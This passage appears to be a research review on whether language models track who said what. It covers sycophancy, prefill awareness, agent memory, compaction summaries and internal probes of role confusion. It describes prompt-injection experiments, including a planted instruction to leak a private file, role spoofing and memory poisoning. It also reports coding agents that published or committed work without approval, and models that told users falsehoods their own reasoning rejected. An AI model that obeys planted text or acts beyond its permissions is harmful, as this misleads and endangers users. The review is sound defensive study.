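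Repetition reversed this ranking. When a social media user's table appeared twice, all 13 models preferred it to the government's, with an average shift of 30 percentage points. When the table appeared once but was attributed to two different users, the shift was only 6 points and the models still preferred the government's table. A careful reader would give more weight to a second user than to a second copy, because only the second user may add evidence. Instructing the models to assess the sources and disregard repetition helped, but usually did not restore the original ranking.

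The attributions affected the models' answers, so the models evidently processed them. But the models gave too much weight to repeated text, which resembles the effect of the bare mention in the experiment by Yao and colleagues. Someone could exploit this to plant a claim by publishing several copies of it.

In ordinary use, a model may have to weigh a document against its own knowledge and the user's opinions. In *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions*, Li, Chu and colleagues (2026) tested 27 models on common-sense and arithmetic questions, adding a right or wrong assertion from the user, a document or both. Documents had more influence than users in 39 of the 54 combinations of model and question set. Post-training strengthened this preference for documents. The base Llama models favoured users on average, but their post-trained versions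 favoured documents.

Most of the models accepted good and bad information alike. On average, they adopted a correct assertion 78 to 90 percent of the time when their own answer was wrong, but kept a correct answer only 31 to 41 percent of the time when the assertion was wrong. When Li and colleagues replaced bare answers with richer claims tailored to the question, the source mattered less, and users and documents had almost equal influence. The models' choices can't show whether they lost track of the source or just gave it less weight. Telling one model, Qwen3-8B, to rely on its own knowledge raised its resistance to wrong assertions from 45 to 57 percent without making it less open to correction. This is mild evidence that the model had been failing to use knowledge it could use, though the instruction came before the assertions rather than as a late warning.

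The presence of a citation can also influence models more than the authority of its source. *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* describes a test of seven models with more than 220,000 prompts, which combined true and false claims with real and fabricated citations. Adding either kind of citation made the models produce more false statements, but the prestige of the journal or other venue made a negligible difference. If the models were weighing the cited source, its prestige should have mattered. The result fits the explanation that models rely on cues that can be imitated, since anyone can make up a citation. However, the effect was largest when fabricated citations accompanied true claims, so the models were not simply adopting false claims from the prompts.

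### Recognising a bad source and using it anyway

In *The SMeL Test*, Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) examined whether models act on their own judgement of a source. They generated documents about fictional agencies, crimes and disasters in the style of sources ranging from Encyclopedia Britannica to Reddit, fan fiction and anonymous conspiracy writing. They labelled each document with its supposed web address or other source.

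In one task, models were asked questions for which the only relevant document was unreliable. The prompt told them to ignore untrustworthy sources and to say "I don't know" if they had nothing better. GPT-4o and o3 still repeated the answer from fan fiction in 99.8 percent of cases, and the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, did so in 71 percent. When a reliable document contradicted the fan fiction, o3 gave a wrong answer or none in 3 to 8 percent of cases, and GPT-4o did so in 24 to 28 percent.

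The models could therefore tell the sources apart, and all of them identified the better one when asked separately. While planning a summary, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote that fan fiction was creative writing and needed caution, but it then included a grant programme that appeared only in the fan fiction. This is some of the clearest evidence that a model can identify a source without using that information to judge the source's claims. The case resembles the hot-dog ranking, where no other source gave a different answer.

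The models may also have relied on style. Gemini's error rate was 9 percent on the generated documents but 24 percent on real news articles, where the reliable and unreliable texts sounded more alike. Ahdritz and Kleiman suggest that differences in style made the generated documents easier to tell apart. All of these models date from 2024 and 2025, so their error rates are a poor guide to current systems.

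Models can be just as inconsistent about a speaker's motives. In their experiments with paid recommendations, Wu and colleagues tested whether a model's opinion of a product followed from its own ratings of the speaker's trustworthiness and incentives. When DeepSeek-R1 received the recommendation itself, its opinions correlated at 0.79 with the predictions calculated from those ratings. When it was helping a user who had received the same recommendation, the correlation was −0.14. The model could take motives into account, but didn't do so in the role that assistants usually play.

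Longer texts also made this harder. When the prompt drew attention to motives, GPT-4o's direct answers on the YouTube sponsorship segments correlated with the prediction at 0.39 for the shortest quarter of transcripts and at about zero for the longest. This again suggests that the model had information it didn't use, although a model that rates speakers badly would need a different remedy.

### Longer arguments

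In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) had a second language model play a mistaken user who kept arguing, in conversations of up to 25 turns. Half of the opening questions contained a false assumption, such as that traffic lights detect cars with weight sensors, and the other half assumed a stereotype. The table gives the percentage of conversations in which the tested model collapsed, meaning that it asserted the false assumption or stereotype as a general truth. For false assumptions, the figures include the 2 to 8 percent of questions on which a model didn't state the correct position even at the start.

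| Model | False assumption, 5 turns | False assumption, 25 turns | Stereotype, 5 turns | Stereotype, 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51 | 97 | 41 | 62 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50 | 92 | 30 | 55 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42 | 74 | 9 | 21 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25 | 65 | 0 | 20 |

These percentages could only rise, because each conversation ended at the first collapse. A model with a constant 5 percent chance of giving way to each challenge would collapse within 24 challenges in 71 percent of conversations. The increase shows that short tests miss many failures, but it does not show that persistence gradually weakens a model.

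The models' written reasoning is more informative about the cause. In the traffic-light conversation, DeepSeek's reasoning described agreement as a lie and planned a corrective note, but the reply left the note out. Among the models whose reasoning Tang and colleagues could read, the reasoning still contained the correct position in 50 to 89 percent of the collapses they analysed. In these cases, the models had the right answer but told the user something else, as some children did when an interviewer rewarded them for it. This is strong evidence that the models were complying rather than persuaded, although written reasoning is an imperfect record of what produced an answer. In the remaining cases, the user's arguments may have persuaded the model.

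Emotional appeals were the tactic most associated with a model weakening its position, which happened in 44 percent of the turns that used them. A user's feelings aren't evidence about traffic lights, so this also points to compliance. But the simulated user chose its tactics during the conversation, and it may have used emotional appeals when the model's position was already weakening.

When models accept a false claim, they often do so at the first attempt to persuade them. *Vulnerability of LLMs’ Stated Belief?* (Huang, Kwak and An, 2026) tested persuasive strategies on six models over several turns, and the smallest, Llama 3.2-3B, made 82.5 percent of its belief changes after the first attempt. Models changed their beliefs sooner when asked to state their confidence. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), which tested five models, found that appeals to authority worked better than social pressure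 at first, but social pressure worked better when the attempts were repeated. Repetition didn't always make models more susceptible. On average, false claims affected Grok-4.2-Reasoning's reasoning in 37 percent of single-turn tests but only 11 percent of multi-turn ones.

### What a letter or a "yes" leaves out

Many of these results depend on a model's choice between a few letters or between "yes" and "no". In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) tested how much the form of the answer matters, using 11 recent commercial models and about 760,000 replayed conversations. Each replay ended with a user's comment on the model's answer and a request to answer again. Control replays left out only the comment, to measure how often answers change without it.

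On moral questions with free-form replies, the models ranked in almost unrelated orders depending on whether comments stated the opposite opinion or only disputed the answer. Compared with the control, a fairly confident opinion changed GPT-5 mini's answers 38 percentage points more often, while a mild challenge changed them only 5 points more often. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the figures were 13 and 22 points. Neither had much effect on Claude Opus 5. These results support Yao and colleagues' distinction between deferring to a claim and backing down, which resembles the difference between yield and shift on the Gudjonsson scale.

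Forcing models to answer "yes" or "no" partly hid this difference by bringing the two rankings closer together. However, pressure also made models say "no" more often, whichever way Huang and Zhang phrased the question. The rankings for stated opinions stayed fairly similar across answer formats, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.93, but the correlations for challenges were only 0.30 to 0.63. A test of whether models back down when challenged may therefore rank them differently just because it uses a different answer format.

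A forced-choice test can also count two different responses as the same change. On arithmetic problems, Huang and Zhang found that one model redid the calculation under pressure and corrected its mistakes, while another abandoned correct answers without showing any work. A model that must answer with a single letter can't add "according to the professor", so the test can't distinguish a model that adopts a claim from one that would have attributed it. An option to abstain helps only if models use it, and when Schuster and colleagues added one, most models still chose between two answers that they had no good way to tell apart.

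Reading the first letter also excludes any reasoning a model would have done before answering, and that reasoning could change the result in either direction. Models that reasoned at length did better on the SMeL Test, but step-by-step reasoning made models easier to influence in Wu and colleagues' dot-counting game.

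## Asking models who said what

A model's answer to a factual question shows whether the model adopted a claim, but is little evidence of whether it could tell where the claim came from. Researchers can also ask for the source directly, as the Sam Stone interviewer did with children. Unlike a child, a model can often answer just by rereading the text.

### Supplied words and self-made words

Ranjan and colleagues gave six open models a word-pair task like the one Garrison and colleagues used with people. Four were versions of Google's Gemma 3, with 12 or 27 billion parameters, and the others were Meta's Llama 3.3 and Llama 4. In half of the trials, the prompt included both words and the model had to copy the second. In the other half, the prompt included only the first word and the model had to make up a second. In both cases, the model then labeled the second word as external or internal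 and rated its confidence from 1 to 6.

In the first experiment, the source question came soon, either in the same prompt or a few turns later. All six models identified their own words every time. Their accuracy on supplied words varied more. Llama 3.3 scored 94 or 100 percent, depending on the format, while the smallest Gemma model fell to 48 percent in one format. Many of these errors began with a copying mistake, in which the model wrote a different word from the one it had been given and then, correctly in a sense, called that word its own.

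A model doesn't need to remember producing a word to get a perfect score on this test. The prompt contained two words if the researchers had supplied the second and one if they hadn't, so the model could answer by counting the words in the prompt. Anyone reading a transcript could do equally well.

In the second experiment, the models worked through a block of 10 or 20 pairs before the source questions began. Average accuracy was now 48 percent for their own words and 66 percent for supplied words, where guessing would give 50. The higher score doesn't mean that the models remembered supplied words better, because a model that called every word external would get all the supplied words right and all its own words wrong. One Gemma model came close to this, misjudging every one of its own words in 376 of 400 runs without feedback. Ranjan and colleagues separated the ability to tell the sources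 apart from a preference for one answer, and found that most of the models showed almost no ability without feedback. Llama 3.3 was the clear exception. People share the bias towards "external" but score well above chance on similar tasks.

In half of the runs, the models received feedback after each answer on whether it was right. Accuracy on their own words rose from 38 to 57 percent, but accuracy on supplied words fell from 76 to 57 percent. The average over both kinds of word stayed at about 57 percent, so feedback mostly changed how often the models gave each answer. The smallest Gemma model began to systematically swap the two sources. Feedback also led the models to miscopy supplied words more often.

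After the delay, confidence did not predict accuracy. Within a run, average confidence ratings for right and wrong answers differed by only 0.001 points on the six-point scale. The right answers had the higher average without feedback and the lower average with it.

The design kept the word pairs in the conversation during the test, so the errors don't look like ordinary forgetting. But Ranjan and colleagues left the context limit at the software's default, and a conversation that exceeded it could have lost its beginning. Llama 3.3 scored well, which suggests that the pairs were still in its context. If the other models also had the pairs in context, they had a record of the source and failed to find or use it. Lists of single words are an artificial test, though, and models of this size are far weaker than the best current ones.

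### Words put in a model's mouth

Rereading the conversation doesn't help a model identify who wrote a passage when the role tag is wrong. For example, a developer can insert text under the assistant's role tag, which is called prefilling. The model then has to use something other than the tag to tell whether it wrote the text.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (first published by Anthropic in 2025), Lindsey (2026) showed Claude models a sentence and asked for the first word that came to mind. Lindsey then wrote a random word, such as "bread", as the model's reply and asked the model whether it had meant to say that. The models usually called the word an accident. They could have worked this out by rereading, since the word was unrelated to the sentence.

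To find out whether they used anything else, Lindsey added the pattern associated with bread to the numbers the model computes internally while reading the sentence. Claude Opus 4.1 was then less likely to disown the word, and sometimes made up a reason for choosing it. Adding the pattern after the forced reply didn't have this effect, so the model's answer depended partly on its internal state before the word appeared. The experiment also shows that such a report can be wrong, because the model claimed a word it had never chosen. Lindsey calls these abilities "highly unreliable".

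Later work tested whether models notice patterns added in this way, rather than whether they disown a forced word. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), a model detected an added concept in 39.9 percent of cases, with false alarms in 0.8 percent, but only when the prompt included a document explaining how such detection might work. By default, the added concept had almost no effect on its answers. A model that fails a source question may therefore do better with a different prompt.

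Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested more capable models. They asked about trivial preferences, such as indie games or blockbusters, and kept only the questions that a model answered consistently across seven paraphrases. They then wrote part of the model's side of the conversation, usually arguing for the option it normally rejected, and let it continue. Afterwards they asked whether its earlier text had come from "me" or "not me". Claude Opus 4.5 answered "not me" for 9 to 35 percent of the inserted passages that opposed its preference, depending on where they appeared, and never for text it had written. With the most helpful prompt, it detected 95 percent of inserted reasoning.

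Claude Opus 4.5's reports of the source often didn't match its behaviour. The table gives the percentage of trials in which the two differed.

| Inserted text | Disowned the text but followed it | Claimed the text but didn't follow it |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the reply | 28 | 12 |
| Reasoning | 11 | 25 |
| An earlier turn | 4 | 28 |

In the first column, the model seems able to identify the source but doesn't use that information. However, it was asked only after it had continued the text, and it may have checked the source only because of the question, as many of the children in the Mr. Science study did. In the second column, the model went back to its usual preference without identifying the text as foreign, and it could disagree with an argument for blockbusters without knowing who wrote it.

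When Wang and colleagues had another model rephrase the inserted reasoning, Claude models denied writing it much more often but were not consistently less likely to follow it. Models were also less likely to notice an insertion that imitated their own style. This supports the explanation that models infer sources from cues that can be imitated, at least when they are asked who wrote something.

Results from longer, more realistic transcripts are harder to interpret. Claude Opus 4.5 denied writing 88 percent of inserted transcripts in which the assistant had behaved badly, but there were no transcripts of its own bad behaviour for comparison, so a model that always answered "not me" would have scored 100 percent. Claude Opus 4.6 nearly did this with coding transcripts, disowning even most of its own successful work. GPT-5.2 and Gemini were more likely to claim a coding transcript as their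 own if the work had succeeded. Claude Opus 4.5 sometimes cited hidden formatting tags that the test software had left in the text.

In another test, Wang and colleagues replaced single assistant turns in existing conversations. When asked to identify the replacements, several of the 14 models did so at rates well above chance. When the models were simply asked to continue the conversation, only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 remarked on a replaced turn, and they rarely did. The original turns came from public datasets, so this tests whether a model notices that a turn doesn't fit, rather than whether it recognises its own writing. All these models have since been superseded, and the results may not hold for the newest ones.

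The opposite error, in which a model takes its own text for the user's, could be more dangerous because the user has authority over the assistant. In *The worst bug I've seen so far in Claude Code*, Dwyer, a developer, describes asking Anthropic's coding agent to list the worst typos in a draft article. The agent listed five, wrote that they were intentional and that it should publish the draft, and then published it. When Dwyer asked about this, it replied, "no that was your message!" *Edward James Young's Shortform* reports that a coding agent wrote itself an approval to commit its changes. When the user said he hadn't typed the message, the agent agreed that it wasn't his.

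Dwyer (2026), in *Claude mixes up who said what*, argues that misattributing a statement is a different kind of fault from hallucination. But the cause could be outside the model. If the surrounding software had stored the agent's sentence under the user's tag, the model would have read the tag correctly and still given the wrong source. Two anecdotes aren't enough to establish whether the model was at fault or how common the error is.

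### Notes saved without a source

Many agents save notes at the end of a session and retrieve them later. If an agent writes "The capital of Australia is Sydney" without recording who said so, it later has no source to retrieve, like the child who never stored the details of the interview.

In *Memory as an Attack Surface in LLM Agents*, Sakib and Das (2026) put false information of this kind into an agent's memory before it answered multiple-choice questions on three technical subjects. The questions contained nothing misleading. The table gives the percentage of answers that changed.

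| Model | Cybersecurity | Machine learning | Networking |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0 | 0.91 | 0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.72 | 0.91 | 3.06 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 8.62 | 4.55 | 10.20 |
| Phi-3 14B | 34.48 | 17.27 | 18.37 |

These figures include any change of answer, even from a wrong one to the right one. The more resistant models were also more accurate without false notes. GPT-5.4 mini got 98 to 99 percent of these questions right, while Phi-3 got only 60 percent right in cybersecurity, where its answers changed most. As in the experiments by Yao and colleagues, a model may resist a false note because it has high confidence in its own answer, not because it discounts the note. Sakib and Das also didn't test notes that still showed their origin, so the study can't show how much the missing source mattered.

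Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, found that the wording of a note mattered more than its stated source. An agent decided who could access a system, using a note that falsely called a user named Alice an administrator. When the note stated this flatly, all five models granted every request that an administrator could make. Attributing the claim to a user led to clearly fewer approvals only in Claude Haiku 4.5, and a forged reference to a "system of record" made no difference. When the note said "Alice is probably an admin", both Claude models stopped granting these requests and the other three granted fewer. The word "reportedly" had little or no effect on any of the five, though GPT-5.4, a more capable model, almost always discounted the claim when it was worded this way.

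The reasons the models gave suggest two faults. In 19 approvals based on claims marked "reportedly", GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 never mentioned the uncertainty. Claude Sonnet 4.6 mentioned it in 18 of 19 and approved the requests anyway. This is another sign that a model can recognise a weak source and still rely on it.

Memory software can turn an uncertain claim into a definite one before the agent reads it. Two products that Kwon tested, mem0 and LangMem, turned a casual remark that Alice had been promoted into a statement that she was an administrator. This also happened without an attacker, when the remark had once been true and the software never received the correction. Keeping the original wording fixed the problem for Claude Sonnet but not for the other four models. A stronger warning not to trust the saved note made the agents refer every decision to someone else, even when the note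 was correct. Giving them a reliable staff directory as a second source worked much better, and the three models tested with it made no wrong decisions. Kwon built these scenarios by hand, so the rates don't show how often such errors happen in practice.

Agents can also introduce errors when they write their own notes. In *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (2026), some agents recorded permissions that nobody had given them. When the researchers replayed requests with these faulty notes, an unauthorised action followed in 99.0 percent of trials. When the researchers corrected the notes but left the requests unchanged, an unauthorised action followed in one of 390 trials.

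Sometimes an ordinary programming mistake erases the record of a source. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) describes software that merged related notes and rebuilt their labels from a fixed list. The software dropped any record of origin that wasn't on the list, without warning.

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation*, tried to prevent such losses with a memory system based on the source monitoring framework. It stores quotations separately from claims, and every claim must point to the words that support it. On questions about very long conversations, the system scored 48.3 out of 100, compared with 40.7 for the best alternative. Its lead was larger on questions about contradictions (32.3 against 20.6). The system also searches its notes differently, so better source tracking may explain only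 part of the gain.

### Summaries that pass for memory

The same problem can arise within a single task. When a conversation grows too long, many agents replace the older part with a summary, a step called compaction. The agent then works from text that mixes what happened with what the summarising model inferred.

Min and Chen (2026), in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, checked whether each entry in 667 summaries written by GPT-5.6 Luna had a source in an earlier summary or in the output of the agent's tools. They found no source for 3.4 percent of the entries recording exact details, such as names and numbers, and for 67.7 percent of the entries listing work still to do. These figures are upper bounds, and they include entries that only restate the user's request.

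Entries of this kind can cause errors. In one task, a user wanted to send a friend the movie titles the friend had asked for. The summary listed the next step as sending the movie list, and the agent sent every title, including those the friend hadn't requested. Min and Chen traced 29 of 35 failed runs to an action that carried out a specific summary entry, and 22 of those entries had no support in the tool output. Agents also follow summary entries in successful runs, so this count alone doesn't prove that unsupported entries cause most failures. But removing the unsupported entries made agents more reliable in all four combinations of model and test that the researchers tried.

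An agent may mistake the summary's conclusions for its own. Woolford and Suzuki (2026), in *Wait...what was I doing?*, studied a coding session in which the model Qwen3.8-27B had found a workable solution just before compaction. They restarted the session from that point many times, changing only how the software shortened the history. The agent kept to its plan in all 15 runs without compaction, in 13 of 35 with an ordinary summary, and in 24 of 35 with a record that preserved the agent's earlier statements word for word. The summaries turned an open question into a negative finding, and one agent wrote "I confirmed earlier" about a conclusion the summariser had drawn.

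Woolford and Suzuki compare this to choice blindness, in which people fail to notice that an experimenter has swapped the option they chose for the one they rejected, and then give reasons for a choice they never made. A newer model, GPT-6.1 Terra, did no better with the ordinary summary. It never kept to the plan, but it did in 14 of 20 runs with the word-for-word record. Both results come from a single coding session, and Woolford designed the method that did best. Keeping to a plan is also only an indirect measure of whether an agent knows who reached a conclusion.

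## Measurements inside the model

A model's reports about where text came from often don't match its behaviour. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 followed a passage and then denied writing it. Behaviour alone often can't show why, but with open models, researchers can examine the numbers a model computes while it reads and change them to see what happens.

### Probes and the key-value cache

A language model processes text in a stack of layers, usually a few dozen. At every token, each layer produces a list of several thousand numbers called a hidden state. A linear probe is a simple classifier that tries to read one fact from a hidden state, such as whether the token belongs to a user's message. It multiplies each number *h* by a weight *w*, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

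P(user) = σ(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Suppose a hidden state had only three numbers, 2, −1 and 0.5, the weights were 1, 0.5 and −2, and *b* was 0. The total would be 0.5, and the probe would give a 62 percent probability that the token was the user's. Researchers find the weights by training the probe on labelled examples, then test it on new ones.

A successful probe shows that the hidden state contains information that predicts the label, but not that the model uses this information. The probe may also have learned something that only correlates with the fact of interest. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) found that, in the usual setting for such studies, ten simple features of a model's visible answer worked at least as well as probes. The meaning of a probe's output can also change with context. In *Linear representations in language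 models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), a model's internal signal for factual truth flipped back and forth as the model played two sides of an argument.

A model uses earlier text through its key-value cache. For each token, every layer stores two lists of numbers, a key and a value. When the model processes a later token, it compares that token with the stored keys and draws mostly on the values whose keys match best. Because these lists are stored, the model doesn't have to process the whole conversation again for every new token.

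The numbers a model stores for each word, called keys and values, depend on everything before it. The question "What is the capital of France?" produces different keys and values after a document about Paris than after a sentence about snow. Researchers can therefore replace the keys and values for some words in a conversation without changing its text.

### Who the model takes to be speaking

Ye and colleagues built probes to measure which role a model assigns to a piece of text. Ordinary conversations are poor training data for these probes because text under a role's tag, such as the user tag, is usually written in that role's style. A probe might therefore learn to recognise the style and ignore the tag.

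To remove this confound, the researchers took 250 passages of web text for each model and placed each passage in turn under the role tags for the system, the user, the assistant, tools and the model's private reasoning. They excluded the hidden states of the tags themselves. Because the words were the same under every tag, a probe could succeed only by detecting how the tag changed the hidden states of the words inside it.

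The researchers then applied the probes to a real conversation about growing tomatoes. The model's private reasoning averaged 85 percent for the reasoning role, compared with 3 percent for the user's text and 5 percent for the assistant's. When the researchers removed all the tags, the reasoning still scored 83 percent. When they put the whole conversation under the user tag, the reasoning scored 85 percent for the reasoning role and only 2 percent for the user role. This suggests that the probes responded to the style of the text, even though they had been trained only on differences in tags.

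The same thing happened in a larger test with 200 conversations and four models. The table gives the average scores, in percent, for user-written text, first under the correct tag and then under the tool tag.

| Model | User score under user tag | User score under tool tag | Tool score under tool tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7 | 87.6 | 9.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2 | 85.2 | 10.1 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1 | 78.7 | 18.2 |
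| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6 | 75.7 | 19.5 |

If the tag determined the role, the user scores in the third column would be close to zero. They were 76 to 88 percent, so the tag had some effect but much less than the style. Ye and colleagues conclude that tags and style act on the same internal feature, and that style has the stronger effect when they conflict.

That conclusion may be too strong. Plain web text gives few clues about who is speaking, so training the probes on it did not require them to separate a feature that follows only the tag from one that also responds to style. A model could still hold the correct tag elsewhere in its hidden state. The experiment does show that the feature most affected by tags in neutral text is easy to imitate.

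To test whether this feature matters for behaviour, Ye and colleagues planted an instruction to leak a private file in web pages that an agent was asked to summarise. They varied only the text around the instruction. Across 1,000 attempts on gpt-oss-20b, the agent complied 2 percent of the time when the instruction had the lowest user scores and 70 percent when it had the highest. The probe scored the instruction before the agent had written anything.

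The user score still predicted compliance after the researchers accounted for which role the surrounding text claimed. They checked this because some of that text might have raised the score while also making the instruction more persuasive for another reason. In 626 attempts that imitated the model's private reasoning, success similarly rose from 9 to 90 percent as the reasoning score increased. Rewriting the imitations in a neutral style lowered their average reasoning score from 79 to 29 percent and also made them less successful, which fits this pattern.

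In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026), of the security company Operant AI, adapted the role probes to two newer models, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma 4 26B. They measured how closely 2,000 planted instructions resembled system text inside each model, and compared them with 1,000 harmless texts. They reported the results as an AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen planted instruction scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless text. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

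The role score separated successful attacks from harmless text with an AUC of 0.82 on Qwen and 0.80 on Gemma, compared with 0.63 and 0.76 for failed attacks. A probe trained to recognise planted instructions did better on failed attacks (0.90 and 0.98) than on successful ones (0.64 and 0.82). Detecting an attack is therefore different from detecting that the model has mistaken the text's source, and the second is more closely tied to compliance.

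### Style is not the only false cue

*Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether style dominates. The researchers asked models whether a short snippet came from a tool result. In one condition, the surrounding text sounded like a different speaker. In the other, they used random web text, so style gave no clue, and added imitations of the formatting that separates messages.

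Imitation formatting misled Gemini 3.6 Flash, but misleading style hardly ever did. Style misled GPT-5.4 more often than formatting did. Style therefore can't be the whole explanation, although both kinds of cue can be imitated. To identify the source correctly, a model only has to find the last real message boundary and read the role next to it, because the software marks these boundaries with special tokens that ordinary text can't contain. Edelman and colleagues suggest that models haven't learned to do this reliably because easier methods work almost perfectly on ordinary training data.

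Two models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5-27B, were also asked who had sent each part of a conversation. They misattributed part of a tool message exactly when it was a planted instruction that had fooled them. This is important evidence against the idea that models record the source correctly but don't use it. If they did, they should have obeyed the instruction and still named the tool as its source, as some children in the Sam Stone study blamed him for damage but admitted they hadn't seen him do it.

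However, source reports were easy to corrupt. When the planted text was also written to influence the answer to the source question, Gemma misattributed almost none of these passages and Qwen only a quarter, even though the attacks still worked. A correct source report is therefore weak evidence that the model tracked the source correctly if the suspicious text could have supplied the answer.

Probes were more reliable than the models' reports when a tool message imitated the user. Edelman and colleagues trained their probes on whole conversations made of random tokens, whereas Ye and colleagues had used single messages. The new probes almost perfectly separated clean tool messages from ones containing an imitation of the user, even when the imitation had corrupted the models' reports. They did much better than the best of more than 100 versions of probes based on the earlier method.

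The probes detected that a model was treating part of a tool message as the user's. The researchers could call this an error because the software recorded the true role, so the result doesn't mean that the models also represented the correct source. The better probes therefore strengthen the case for role confusion, while showing that the original probes measured it imprecisely.

### Where an answer came from

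Other experiments test whether a model can distinguish an answer it read in a document from one it recalled from training. Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *Context or Knowledge*, gave four models a one-sentence document and a question such as "What is the capital of France?" They then asked each model whether its answer had come from the document ("context") or from its training ("knowledge"). The models were two versions each of OLMo and Qwen3, with 7 to 32 billion parameters.

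A model that reads "The capital of France is Tokyo" and answers "Tokyo" should report context. One that reads about snow and answers "Paris" should report knowledge. Afendulev and colleagues considered three ways in which a model could produce these reports:

- It could reread the document when asked about the source and check whether the answer is there.
- It could compare the answer with its own knowledge. "Tokyo" contradicts what it knows about France, so it must have come from the document.
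- It could consult a trace of how it produced the answer, stored in the key-value cache while it was reading the question and answering.

To test whether the models reread the document when asked about their source, the researchers changed it after the model had answered but before asking. They either deleted the document's stored states or replaced them with those of an irrelevant sentence, and left the states for the question and answer unchanged. None of the four models changed any of its source reports. The models could quote the replacement document, so they had access to it. In the reverse test, when a model had answered "Paris" from memory, inserting a document that said "The capital of France is Paris" never made it report context as the source.

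The second test used pairs of conversations with the same question and the same answer, "Paris". In one, the document stated the answer, and the model reported context as its source. In the other, the document was irrelevant, and the model reported knowledge. The researchers copied the stored question-and-answer states from one conversation into the other without changing the text. Every report then switched to match the conversation the states had come from. Copying states from a conversation of the same type did not change the reports.

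The model must have been using something it stored while it read the question and produced the answer. Comparing the answer with existing knowledge or rereading the document can't explain this result, because "Paris" is equally correct before and after the swap and the document stayed the same. In a further test with paragraphs from Wikipedia, swapping the states transferred 97 to 100 percent of the reports.

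For the two smaller models, the researchers also looked for the part of the stored states that carried this information. They averaged the difference between the stored values *V* after supporting and irrelevant documents, which gave a direction *d*, and then moved the values along it:

d = average(V after supporting document − V after irrelevant document)

V′ = V ± αd

Here α sets the size of the change. At α = 3, the change reversed 98.9 to 100 percent of reports, while random changes of the same size reversed at most 1.1 percent. A version of this method that covered both keys and values came close to isolating the trace. When the researchers swapped only the component it identified, 97.9 percent of OLMo's reports and all of Qwen's changed. When they swapped the full states but restored only that component to its original value, 1.1 percent of OLMo's reports and none of Qwen's changed.

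The same direction also affected the answers. The researchers told the models to trust the document, then shifted the values towards knowledge while the models answered. OLMo switched from the document's answer to its own in 71 percent of cases and Qwen in 51 percent. When the researchers instead told the models to prefer their own knowledge and shifted the values towards the document, OLMo switched to the document's answer in 85 percent of cases and Qwen in 73 percent. The information behind the source report is therefore at least closely related to what determines which source the model uses.

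These results don't show that source reports are generally accurate. The researchers analysed only conversations in which the model had first given the expected answer and source report, which excluded up to 19 percent in one condition and fewer elsewhere. They used one wording of the source question, and most of the documents were single sentences. They also couldn't tell whether the trace reflects the model's use of the document or only the presence of the answer in it. When a document says that Paris is the capital of France, a model could answer from memory and still report that the answer came from the context.

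The trace also lasts only as long as the cache. After compaction, the model processes a summary instead of the earlier text, so it no longer has the states behind the original answer. The agent that wrote "I confirmed earlier" about a summariser's conclusion may have been working from such a summary.

### Telling recall from reading

Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, tried to avoid this ambiguity by making only one source available at a time. They took passages from Wikipedia and tested whether a model could name a person, place or thing in each one without seeing the passage. If it could, they removed the name so that the model had to recall it, and otherwise they left it in for the model to read.

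Probes on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters distinguished names that the models had to read from names they recalled, with F1 scores of up to 0.96, where 1 is perfect. Classifiers that saw only the passages scored 0.65 to 0.67, so differences in wording explain only part of the result. But only the names to be read appeared in the text, so a probe could succeed by detecting that the model was repeating an earlier word. That signal is useful evidence of reading, but it may not help much to distinguish two documents that contain the same claim.

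Brink and colleagues also found that errors increased by up to 70 percent when models answered from the wrong source. Answers from the intended source could still be incorrect, since a document or a model's knowledge can be wrong.

The problem is harder when the document and the model's knowledge agree, because the answer looks the same whichever one the model used. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Attribution Blind Spot*, proposed a method called computational reality monitoring, after the psychologists' term. They ran a model twice, with and without a document, and measured how far its hidden state moved in a chosen direction *v* at each layer:

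shift = (state with document − state without document) · v

A document that a model saw in training should change the model's processing differently than an unfamiliar document does. Across nine versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen, these changes separated documents labelled familiar from those labelled unfamiliar with AUCs of 0.71 to 0.95. Methods based on the text's predictability reached only 0.55 to 0.60.

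Yu and colleagues acknowledge that a model may have seen a document in training and still read the answer from the copy in front of it, so the method does not yet test where an answer came from. The labels are also uncertain. The passages labelled familiar came from Wikipedia before March 2017 and those labelled unfamiliar from after February 2018, but the models all date from 2024 and could easily have trained on both. The method may therefore have distinguished older articles from newer ones. Matching the passages by topic made little difference to the results but wouldn't remove this problem. On another dataset, MIMIR, the method did no better than chance. Yu and colleagues attribute this to how MIMIR divides its documents, but it is still unclear what the method detects.

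### Do models keep a usable trace of the source?

Ye and colleagues found that models misperceive who is speaking, while Afendulev and colleagues found a trace that controls what models report about their sources. Model size probably doesn't explain the difference. The trace appeared in models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and the misperception in models with 20 to 120 billion. Much more capable models are also vulnerable. In one test by Edelman and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 carried out planted instructions that imitated the user 30 percent of the time, and the same instructions from the real user 29 percent of the time. The test let attackers insert any text, which some real tools would prevent.

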